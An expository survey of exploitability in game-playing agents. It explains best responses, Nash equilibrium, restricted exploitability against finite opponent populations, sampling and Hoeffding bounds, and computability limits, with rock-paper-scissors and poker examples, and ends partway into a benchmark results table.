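# Measuring exploitability against a finite population of strategies

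## Background: best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is the amount that an opponent could win from it by knowing exactly how it plays and choosing the best possible response. Researchers use the measure to evaluate programs for poker and other competitive games, because an agent can beat every rival it has met and still lose heavily to one designed to exploit it. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in a small game, but the calculation is infeasible in a large one, so evaluators often use a finite reference population instead. They play the agent against a collection of hand-written bots, earlier versions of itself or other trained agents, and record the most that any member wins. How useful this figure is depends on which strategies the population contains.

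### Games, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy, which machine-learning papers call a policy, is a complete plan for playing the game. In poker, it covers every hand the player might hold and every sequence of bets they might face. A pure strategy involves no randomness, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average over the random draws.

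Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, introduces these ideas with rock-paper-scissors. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie gives both players 0. From the side of the player who chooses the row, the payoffs are:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee whatever the second does. The second player can also prevent the first from averaging more than this. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and either player can secure it by choosing each of the three moves with equal probability. The game is also symmetric, since both players have the same strategies and swapping seats swaps the payoffs.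 A symmetric zero-sum game always has value 0, because neither seat has an advantage.

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Nachbar's example is a version of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 8 and the second gets 10. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets 8. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Both players want to match, but the first prefers matching on B and the second prefers matching on A.

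### Best responses, equilibrium and regret

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. Against "always rock", the best response is paper. Nachbar also works through an example in which the opponent plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/2. Rock then earns 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, scissors earns 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 and paper earns 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3, so rock, scissors and any mixture of the two are best responses. A mixture earns the weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs, so it can never do better than the best of them. Calculating the payoffs of the three pure strategies is therefore enough to find a best response in this game.

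A best response is specialised to a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins every game against a player who always chooses rock but loses every game to one who always chooses scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker, warns that a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns as much as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. A combination that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed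 strategies.

In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least their share of the game's value against any opponent. Neither property is guaranteed in general-sum games. In Battle of the Sexes, both players choosing A is an equilibrium and both choosing B is another, but the two equilibria give different payoffs. A player who chooses A gets nothing if the other chooses B, even though each choice is part of an equilibrium.

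*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines a player's regret as the most it could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose one player chooses rock and the other chooses paper. The rock player loses 1 but could win 1 with scissors, so its regret is 2. The paper player is already playing the best response to rock, so its regret is 0. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if every player's regret is zero, and an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds some small number ε.

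NashConv is the sum of the players' regrets, which is 2 in the example just given. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses it to measure distance from equilibrium. It applies to games with any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed.

### Exploitability

NashConv grades a combination of strategies. To grade a single agent, take a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, write π for the agent's strategy and u(q, π) for the average payoff of an opponent who plays q against it. The agent's exploitability is then

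Expl(π) = max over all q of u(q, π),

which is the payoff of a best response. For rock-paper-scissors the three pure responses settle the matter:

| Evaluated strategy π (rock, paper, scissors) | rock earns | paper earns | scissors earns | Expl(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always rock (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rock-heavy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

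Against the rock-heavy mixture, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 1/4. Exploitability is never negative in a symmetric game, because an opponent can always copy π and break even. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium strategy.

If both players use π, each has a regret of Expl(π), so NashConv is twice the exploitability. For the rock-heavy mixture, NashConv is 1/2. Papers differ on which of the two numbers they call exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes the standard software library for this research, uses the name for NashConv divided by the number of players, whereas Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues use it for the undivided sum. Results from two papers may therefore differ by a factor of two only because the papers define exploitability differently.

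Many games favour one seat. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board without seeing the other's pieces, and on a 3-by-3 board the first player always wins under equilibrium play. A second player who loses every game there has not necessarily made a mistake. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the game's value from the opponent's winnings. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) instead have the worst-case opponent play each seat half the time. The seat advantage then cancels, so the alternating game has value zero and exploitability can be measured without knowing the original game's value.

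Exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture has an exploitability of 0, but it averages only 0 against "always rock", while paper would win 1 every round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Such extremes matter less in practice than they might. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, even strategies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably.

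Match results are also a poor guide to the worst case. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, and played it against a program close to equilibrium. The program won 0.72 chips a game, while best responses to the agent would have won 2.39, averaged over the two seats. A near-equilibrium strategy limits its own losses and gains from some of the opponent's mistakes, but it isn't designed to exploit the worst ones.

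### Why the maximum is the hard part

The maximum is the only part of the definition that is hard to estimate, because it ranges over every possible strategy. For one particular q, an evaluator can estimate u(q, π) by playing q against π many times and averaging the payoffs.

Fixing π simplifies the problem to single-player planning. The evaluated agent no longer adapts, so the responder can treat it as part of the environment, like the shuffling of the cards. The resulting problem is a form of Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting step by step under uncertainty.

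If the game is small enough, a program can solve this problem by working backwards from the responder's last decisions. At each decision, it lists the hidden facts consistent with what the responder has seen, such as the cards the other player might hold. It weights each possibility by the chance of the deal and by the probability that π would have acted as it did with those cards. It then picks the single action with the highest weighted payoff across all these possibilities, because choosing a separate action for each would in effect let the responder see the other player's cards. The program uses the resulting payoffs to evaluate the previous decision, and repeats the process until it reaches the start of the game. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports exact NashConv values from calculations of this type, which go through the whole game tree and enumerate every chance event with its true probability.

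The backward pass has to cover every situation that can arise, which becomes unmanageable even in rock-paper-scissors once the players repeat it and remember what happened. Each round has nine possible outcomes, so a player who remembers ten rounds can face 9¹⁰ different histories, about 3.5 billion, as Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their bots came from tournaments with 1,000 rounds per match, in which each program could use the full history. Before the last round of such a match there are 9⁹⁹⁹ possible histories, a number with more than 950 digits. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds squares it.

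Listing every strategy and trying each one would be far worse. A player who remembers only the previous round can face nine situations after the opening, with three possible moves in each, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 deterministic rules. If the player remembers ten rounds, the exponent grows from 9 to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Card games grow in the same way. Leduc poker has 936 information sets (situations as a player sees them), and researchers routinely compute exact best responses in it. Rudolph and colleagues released exact calculations for five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets each. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and an exact best response is just about feasible. The no-limit version lets players bet any number of their chips. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling,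 2016) puts the variant used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition at over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is too many for any computer to go through in full, however fast.

The usual ways around this draw on the methods that produce the agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more of them. In self-play, the agent trains against a copy of itself. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way for a real-time strategy game, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved during training, make convenient opponents. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, repeatedly freeze the current champion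 and make it the opponent for the next stage.

Success in self-play does not imply low exploitability, so evaluators have to search for an exploiter separately. A learner that cycles from rock to paper to scissors can keep improving against its latest copy without approaching the uniform mixture. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play can end in maximally exploitable policies.

Evaluators look for strong responses to an agent in three ways. They can train an exploiter by reinforcement learning against the frozen agent, as Timbers and colleagues did. They can search a limited class of responses, as Lisý and Bowling did in poker with a method that looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again. Or they can take the strongest response from a list, as Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues did with 43 tournament bots, which gives the agent's restricted exploitability.

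Sampling error aside, all three methods give a lower bound, because each produces an exploiter that is a legal strategy, and no legal strategy can earn more than a best response. A large figure is therefore strong evidence that the agent is weak, while a small one can mean that the agent is hard to exploit or that the exploiter was poor. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty when they train the exploiter. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) obtains three responses by different methods and keeps the highest payoff. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, first checks its learned exploiter in auctions small enough to solve exactly, then relies on it in larger ones. A list of existing opponents leaves less room for such improvements, because its members do not adapt to the agent under evaluation. If none of them plays the strategy that beats the agent, more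 matches against the same list will reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the lower bound and the agent's true exploitability.

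## Exploitability when the opponent must come from a list

Restricted exploitability keeps the definition of exploitability but shortens the list of possible opponents. If P is a finite reference population, then

Expl_P(π) = max over q in P of u(q, π).

The member that earns this maximum is the restricted best response. Lanctot and colleagues call Expl_P(π) within-population exploitability in their work on the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. The gap is Expl(π) − Expl_P(π). It is simplest to study the gap separately from sampling error, by assuming the evaluator knows every u(q, π) exactly.

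*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) defines the "restricted exploitability" of a pair of strategies as the sum of what each player would win if it alone switched to the best member of its own population. If both players use π and share the population P, the total is 2 Expl_P(π), with the same factor of two that separates NashConv from exploitability.

### Basic properties

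Expl_P(π) is a lower bound on Expl(π). Adding members to P can raise Expl_P(π) or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the opponent can still choose any of the earlier members.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki rely on this when they split a strategy pair's exploitability into two parts, its restricted exploitability and whatever more the players could gain from strategies outside their populations. Their algorithm adds strategies to the populations while learning how to mix the existing ones. They prove that the restricted part shrinks at least as fast as a constant times √(k/T), where T is the number of learning rounds and k is the final size of the larger population, as long as the penalty for absorbing new strategies grows no faster than k. With k fixed, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. No such bound covers the other part, which depends on whether the populations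 contain the profitable strategies. They measure that part by calculating an exact best response.

Mixtures of members add nothing. Suppose a new opponent picks a member of P at random before the match, choosing q₁ with probability w₁, q₂ with probability w₂ and so on, and sticks with its pick. Its average payoff is

w₁u(q₁, π) + w₂u(q₂, π) + …,

a weighted average of numbers that are all at most Expl_P(π). A million different mixtures of rock and paper reveal no more about an agent than rock and paper do by themselves.

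This holds only if the opponent plays the strategy it picks for the whole match. Take an agent that plays rock for 500 rounds and then scissors for 500. Always playing paper wins the first half and loses the second, for a total of 0, while always playing rock ties the first half and wins the second, for a total of 500. Every mixture of the two earns between 0 and 500, but an opponent that plays paper for the first half and rock for the second earns 1,000. Switching partway through makes this a new strategy, and a list with only the first two misses half of the agent's exploitability.

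Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call an agent redundant if it behaves exactly like a mixture of others in the population. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors. The copy changes average scores but leaves every restricted exploitability the same. Always playing rock averages 0 against one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, and 1/4 when scissors is listed twice. Lanctot and colleagues report both the average and the restricted exploitability for each agent, and only the average depends on how many similar bots entered the tournament.

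Unlike exploitability, restricted exploitability can also be negative, which happens when π beats every member of P. If P contains only rock, "always paper" has a restricted exploitability of −1, although its exploitability is 1. Restricted exploitability cannot be negative if π is a member of P or a mixture of members. π averages 0 against itself, so at least one of the members it mixes must average 0 or more against it.

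### How a list can reverse a ranking

A lower bound is enough to show that an agent is weak. Evaluators usually want to compare agents, though, and lower bounds need not preserve the order. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, built a symmetric zero-sum game with three strategies in which they do not. The row player's payoffs are:

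| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **a3** | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Each column shows what each opponent earns against the strategy at the top. Suppose the evaluator's list contains a1 and a2, and nobody has yet discovered a3.

| Evaluated strategy | a1 earns | a2 earns | a3 earns | Restricted to {a1, a2} | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
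| a2 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| a3 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

When the list contains only a1 and a2, a2 looks unexploitable and a1 does not. When a3 is added, a2 loses 5 and a1 only 2. Both players choosing a2 is the Nash equilibrium of the two-strategy game, but Wang, Ma and Wellman show that it has the largest regret in the full game of all the pairs that can be formed from a1 and a2. They add up both players' regrets, which gives 10 when both choose a2 and 4 when both choose a1.

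Training an agent to do well against the short list makes it more exploitable at every step. Suppose the agent plays a2 with probability w and a1 otherwise. The best member of the list is a2, which earns 1 − w, while a3 earns 2(1 − w) + 5w = 2 + 3w. As w rises from 0 to 1, restricted exploitability falls steadily from 1 to 0 and exploitability rises steadily from 2 to 5. Li and colleagues warn that in larger games, too, tests against fixed or heuristic opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves.

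The order reverses because the gap differs between agents. It is 1 for a1 and 5 for a2, and this difference of 4 exceeds a2's 1-point lead on the short list. A gap of any size would not affect the comparison if it were the same for every agent.

In some games, any list of opponents ranks agents correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each strategy has a rating f and the payoff is the difference in ratings, u(q, π) = f(q) − f(π). The restricted best response is then always the highest-rated member of the list, and the gap between full and restricted exploitability is the difference between the highest rating in the whole game and that member's rating. This gap is the same for every agent π, so any list, even a single opponent, gives the right ranking and the right distances between agents. In the broader class of monotonic games, the payoff is an increasing function of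 the rating difference, as in the Elo system, which converts differences in chess ratings into probabilities of winning. Any list still gives the right ranking, but the distances shrink when the agents are much stronger than everyone on the list and win nearly every game.

The reversal occurs even though the three-strategy game has no cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors. Strategy a3 beats both a2 and a1, and a2 beats a1. The game is still not monotonic, because a3 wins 5 from a2, the middle strategy, and only 2 from a1, the weakest. An evaluator who finds no cycles in the match results has therefore not shown that the ranking is safe.

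The length of a list can matter little. In the same game, strategy a3 is a best response to all three strategies, so a list containing only a3 has no gap for any of them.

### A weakness that almost no list reveals

A bad enough list makes the gap as large as possible. "Always paper" has an exploitability of −1 when measured against a list containing only rock, but its true exploitability is 1, and these are the lowest and highest payoffs in the game. In a longer game, it is easy to construct an agent whose weakness goes undetected even with a good list.

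Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and chooses every move uniformly at random, unless the opponent's first 20 moves match a secret sequence. If they match, the agent plays rock in the remaining 980 rounds. An opponent that does not open with the sequence always faces random moves, so it averages 0 however it plays. An opponent that knows the sequence averages 0 over the first 20 rounds, then plays paper and wins the other 980. Since the agent's first 20 moves are always random, no opponent can do better, and the agent's exploitability is 980.

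If a list includes a uniformly random player, as the 43 bots do, every agent's restricted exploitability is at least 0. The gap can then be at most 1,000, and here it is 980.

There are 3²⁰ possible openings, or about 3.5 billion. If the designer picked the sequence at random, each match has at most one chance in 3.5 billion of setting it off. Lanctot and colleagues averaged 1,000 matches for every pairing of bots. That many matches against each of the 43 bots would have at most one chance in about 81,000 of revealing the weakness. Studying the agent's moves in the other matches would not help, because they are perfectly random. Even an opponent that plays the sequence by chance has to notice the agent's response and exploit it. One of the bots, PiBot, plays a fixed series of moves taken from the digits of pi. If its first 20 moves were the secret sequence, it would keep following the digits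 against an endless run of rock and roughly break even.

As the sequence gets longer, the difficulty of finding the weakness grows much faster than its value falls. Each extra move triples the number of possible openings and lowers the exploiter's score by one point. With a 100-move sequence, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ openings to try, and the exploiter still wins 900 points.

The example is artificial, but Timbers and colleagues describe a strong chess program with a single losing line, which differs from it mainly in how long one would have to search. They suggest also recording how much training it takes to learn to exploit an agent, as a measure of strength in itself. By that standard the agent with the secret sequence is far stronger than "always rock", although their exploitabilities are 980 and 1,000. Whether the difference is reassuring depends on the opponents, since tournament entrants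 would probably never find the sequence, but someone who could read the agent's program would find it in minutes.

Balduzzi and colleagues write that a finite population cannot support strong conclusions about the whole game without further assumptions about the game's structure. An agent that appears inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed, as rock does when the population contains only rock and paper. Assuming either that similar opponents earn similar amounts or that strong exploiters are common would be enough to limit the gap between measured and true exploitability.

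### Covering the space of strategies

Suppose there is some way of measuring the distance between two opponents, and that the amount an opponent wins from π changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Suppose also that every possible opponent lies within a distance ε of some member of P. Then the gap is at most Lε. To see why, let q* be a best response to π and let q be the member nearest to it. Moving from q* to q costs at most Lε, so

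Expl_P(π) ≥ u(q, π) ≥ u(q*, π) − Lε = Expl(π) − Lε.

The argument uses only the distance from q* to the list. An evaluator who knew roughly where the best response lay could cover that region and ignore the rest. Usually the evaluator does not know this, and the region can differ for each agent.

Covering every possible opponent is practical only if opponents differ in very few ways. Suppose an opponent is fully described by a few settings, each a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants every possible opponent to be within 0.05 of some member of the list on every setting. Ten evenly spaced values are enough for one setting, but two settings need 100 combinations and ten need 10 billion. *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing* (Borri, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2011) deals with the two-dimensional version of this problem, placing sensors in a square to help a searcher find a hidden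 object. With s sensors on a square of side 1, every point can be within a straight-line distance of 1/√(2s) of a sensor. A distance of 0.05 takes 200 sensors, and halving the distance takes four times as many. With 20 settings, halving it would take about a million times as many, and a neural network has far more than 20 adjustable numbers.

The other half of the assumption, that L is modest, can also fail. In the match against the agent with the secret sequence, the opponent that wins 980 would win nothing if any one of its first 20 moves were different. If distance is the number of moves that differ, L is at least 980, and the bound Lε is useful only when ε is well below 1. Two different sequences differ in at least one move, so the list would have to contain every possible sequence.

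The assumption is more plausible when theory or experience shows that payoffs vary smoothly along a few dimensions. Wellman and colleagues describe auction studies that compared selected parameter settings of a bidding rule. If the rule has one or two parameters and profits change gradually with them, a fine grid will include a setting close to the best one. But this holds only for bidders that use that rule. A bidder that uses a different kind of rule, such as one that reacts to its rivals' latest bids, may be far from every point on the grid.

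Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that many games have a simple underlying structure is somewhat encouraging. When they plotted the results of populations of 40 agents, which could in principle have differed in 40 independent ways, one or two dimensions were enough to represent them. However, this describes only the agents in those populations. The results of the 43 bots against the agent with the secret sequence would be a column of zeros, with no sign of the opponent that wins 980.

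### Drawing opponents at random

An evaluator that cannot cover the space of opponents may still be able to sample it. Suppose P consists of n independent draws from some distribution over opponents. A strong exploiter is an opponent that wins at least a chosen amount t from π. If strong exploiters make up a share p of the distribution, P contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If P contains at least one, Expl_P(π) is at least t.

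If each draw has a 1% chance of finding an exploiter (p = 1%), the chance of missing them all is just over 5% after 298 draws and just under 5% after 299, so 95% confidence takes 299 draws. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 459 draws. Rarer exploiters need many more draws. At 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 2,995 draws for p = 0.1% and about 3 million for p = one in a million. Borri and colleagues use the general formula ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)), rounded up, where β is the accepted chance of missing every exploiter.

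Control engineers have long used the same calculation. To test an aircraft controller, for example, they draw operating conditions at random and record the worst performance. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the basic theorem on how many draws this takes. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) proves that this number is necessary as well as sufficient when the evaluator knows nothing more about the problem.

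After 299 draws, an evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the distribution wins more from π than Expl_P(π). This limits how many opponents do better than the best one on the list, but not how much better they do. Suppose each opponent opens with 20 moves chosen at random in advance and then exploits any pattern it sees. A sample of 299 such opponents would almost certainly give the agent with the secret sequence a score of about 0. It would be true that at most 1% of the distribution does better, but the gap would still be 980. Finding a strong exploiter with 95% confidence would take about 10 billion draws.

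The calculation also treats the next opponent as a single random draw, whereas a real adversary may try many strategies and keep the one that works best. *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games*, by Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues, works out how many opponents the evaluator must draw in that case. Suppose the evaluator draws n opponents and the adversary draws m from the same distribution. The strongest of the n + m draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the adversary has it with probability m/(n + m). To keep this probability to 1%, the evaluator must draw 99 times as many opponents as the adversary. If the adversary tries twice as many strategies as the evaluator expected, the probability roughly doubles.

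The number of draws needed for a given guarantee does not depend on the size of the game. Bopardikar and colleagues apply the method to a game in which one player hides a treasure at one of N points and the other chooses the order in which to search them. With 10 points there are 3.6 million possible orders, but the same guarantee takes no more draws than it does with five points.

However, the evaluator must draw from the right distribution. Bopardikar and colleagues find that when the two sides draw from different distributions, the number of draws has to grow by a mismatch factor. If exploiters make up 1% of the opponents that the agent will meet but only 0.01% of those from which the evaluator draws, the evaluator needs about 100 times as many draws. The factor has no upper limit, and if the evaluator's distribution contains no exploiters, no number of draws is enough.

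They do identify one harmless kind of mismatch. The evaluator can leave out an opponent strategy if another does at least as well against every possible agent. A strategy that is merely weak on average may still be needed. "Always rock", for example, loses heavily to most of the 43 bots but is the perfect response to "always scissors". Lanctot and colleagues found that Greenberg, the bot with the best average result, did better than five of the others against every opponent in the population. Removing those five would not change the restricted exploitability of any of the 43 bots, although one of them might still be the best exploiter of some new agent.

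The case for treating a real population as a random sample is clearest when an agent will enter a competition and the evaluator can test it against entries from earlier years of the same competition. If the 43 bots were independent draws from a pool of entrants, a 44th draw would have at most a 1 in 44 chance of winning more from a given agent than any of the 43 did. With 95% confidence, at most 6.7% of the pool would win more from the agent than the best of the 43 did.

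The bots only partly meet this standard. Different programmers wrote most of the entries independently, and the entries have something in common. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on matches between 30 of the bots, then had it predict the moves of the bots it had not seen. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. On the other hand, 18 of the 43 were seed bots rather than competitors' entries, and some of these were deliberately weak. AntiFlatBot was designed to exploit another bot, FlatBot3, and Greenberg extends the winner of the previous competition. The checkpoints of a single training run are much further from independence. Hundreds of them may be near-copies of one another and count for little more than a few draws.

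The calculation also fails if the agent has trained against the list. The agent then does better against those opponents than against new draws from the same pool, so the evaluator needs a held-out population that the agent never faced in training. No sample of past entrants can substitute for an adversary who studies the agent and then designs a strategy to beat it. Such an adversary starts from the agent's weaknesses and can find an exploit that is extremely rare in the pool.

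### Lists of opponents and restricted classes of responses

Evaluators can also restrict the opponent by limiting its abilities, such as how much it remembers or how far it looks ahead. They then run an optimisation that builds a response to the particular agent within those limits, whereas the strategies on a list exist before the evaluator looks at the agent.

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the 19,683 deterministic rules for a player who remembers only the previous round form one such class. An evaluator could list them all, but planning methods find the best one without playing each. If the agent also remembers only one round, the best rule in this class does almost as well against it as any strategy could, because the agent's next move depends only on the last pair of moves. The class is nearly useless against the agent with the secret sequence, because a responder with a one-round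 memory cannot reliably play an opening in which paper follows rock in one place and scissors follows rock in another. Lanctot and colleagues guarded against this limitation by training responders with memories of 1, 3, 5 and 10 rounds, using each of two learning algorithms, and keeping the highest of the eight results for each bot.

Limits on search work in a similar way. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a program that responds to a fixed opponent by working backwards, as an exact calculation does, but starting only a limited number of moves ahead.

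A search may also miss the best response in its own class, which cannot happen with a list because the evaluator compares all the results. Timbers and colleagues found evidence of this in local best response, a poker method that looks one action ahead. It sometimes won less when it could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything than when it could only fold or call. A true maximum cannot fall when the responder gains options, since the responder can ignore the new ones. The method evidently made some bets that reduced its winnings, and the payoff it reported was a lower bound on the best its class could achieve.

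A restricted Nash response is different again, despite the similar name. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* explains that a program computes one by forcing the opponent to follow a given model with some probability and letting it play freely the rest of the time. The restriction applies only to the opponent's behaviour, so the responder may use any strategy.

When reinforcement learning supplies the response, the class consists of the strategies the learner can represent and discover. Running several learners gives some idea of how well they searched. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reports that two of its three methods reached at least 97% of the third's figure in two test environments and at least 94% in another. Agreement this close makes it unlikely that the best learner just got stuck, but it is weaker evidence that no better response exists, because all three may miss the same one. Against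 the agent with the secret sequence, for example, each of the first 20 moves earns 0 on average whether it is right or wrong, so a learner has no reward to follow until it has played the entire sequence by chance.

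## What a finite population saves, and how accurate the result is

To measure restricted exploitability, an evaluator runs m matches between the agent and each of the n members of the reference population, averages each member's payoffs and takes the highest average. This takes nm matches, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the agent works.

### How many matches are enough

Each average is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off it is likely to be. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the average of m independent matches misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). The evaluator needs all n averages to be accurate at once, and the chance that at least one is off is at most n times as large. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

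m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

If every average is within ε of its true value, the highest average is within ε of the highest true value. With 43 opponents and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 800 × ln(1,720) ≈ 6,000 matches per opponent, or about 256,000 in total.

The number of matches per opponent grows only with the logarithm of n, so the total grows slightly faster than the list of opponents. With 430 opponents, each needs about 7,800 matches. Greater accuracy increases the number of matches more sharply, since halving ε quadruples it.

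Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which every match ends in −1 or 1, but scores in most games vary less. A 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors can end anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, so an ε of 0.05 corresponds to 50 points. If one player moves at random, each round contributes a variance of 2/3, and the final score has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 2/3), or about 26 points. With 1,000 matches against each of 43 opponents, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees accuracy to within 122 points at 95% confidence. A calculation based on the actual spread of the scores gives a margin of about 2.7 points.

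### Best responses that no program can play

A larger game may have longer matches, but the evaluator does not need to run more of them. Finding an exact best response takes more computation as the game grows, and in some infinitely repeated games it is impossible.

A strategy is computable if a program can work out its next move from the history of play. The standard example of a computable strategy with no computable best response comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves that when players repeat this game forever and care about their average payoff over the long run, some computable strategies have best responses, but none that a program can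 play. *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves the same for a large class of games in which later rounds count for less. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) gives a fast-running strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to which no program's response is even approximately optimal in the long run.

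*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) proves results of this kind with a strategy that tests its opponent. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy would cooperate until the opponent fails a test and then defect forever. The tests come at regular intervals and use a numbered list of all computer programs. In test t, the opponent must cooperate if program t, given its own number as input, eventually stops with the output 0, and must defect if the program stops with any other output. If the program never stops, either move passes.

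The strategy is computable because it doesn't have to check each answer immediately. In every round it runs the earlier programs for a few more steps and checks the opponent's old answers against any new results. The strategy would cooperate forever with an opponent that passed every test, so a best response exists. But no program can sort all other programs correctly in this way, so every opponent that is itself a program eventually fails a test, and the strategy then defects forever.

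Dargaj and Simonsen also show that a game allows a strategy with a best response but no computable one exactly when some move by the other player keeps the responder below the highest payoff in the game. Defecting does this in the prisoner's dilemma, but no move does it in rock-paper-scissors, because every move loses to another. In that game, if the agent is a deterministic program, the responder can run a copy of it, see the next move and beat it in every round. The theorem covers only strategies without randomness.

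Real matches end, so the backward calculation always finishes in principle, but in practice the amount of computation it needs is an obstacle. A reference population avoids both problems because its members are programs that already exist, and an evaluator can always find the best of them by playing matches. But because the members are programs, no population can contain a best response to a strategy like the one Dargaj and Simonsen describe.

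### The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark

Lanctot and colleagues built a benchmark from their 43 bots to test how well a finite population works in practice. The bots come from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, in which each program had one second to play a whole match. CopyBot, one of the simplest, plays whatever beats the opponent's previous move, and FreqBot2 plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move.

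Dan Egnor's IocaineBot, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, such as counting past moves or finding earlier stretches of play that resemble the latest rounds. It derives six strategies from each prediction to allow for opponents that anticipate its reasoning to different depths, then plays the one with the best record so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second competition with the same approach and more predictors.

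An agent's population return is its average payoff per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43. Its aggregate score is its population return minus its within-population exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two because they consider neither sufficient alone. An agent has to act on predictions of its opponent to win more than a uniformly random player, but doing so lets a clever opponent predict the agent in turn.

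*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer language models on the same bots. The table combines rounded results from both papers.

| Agent | Type | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | bot | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
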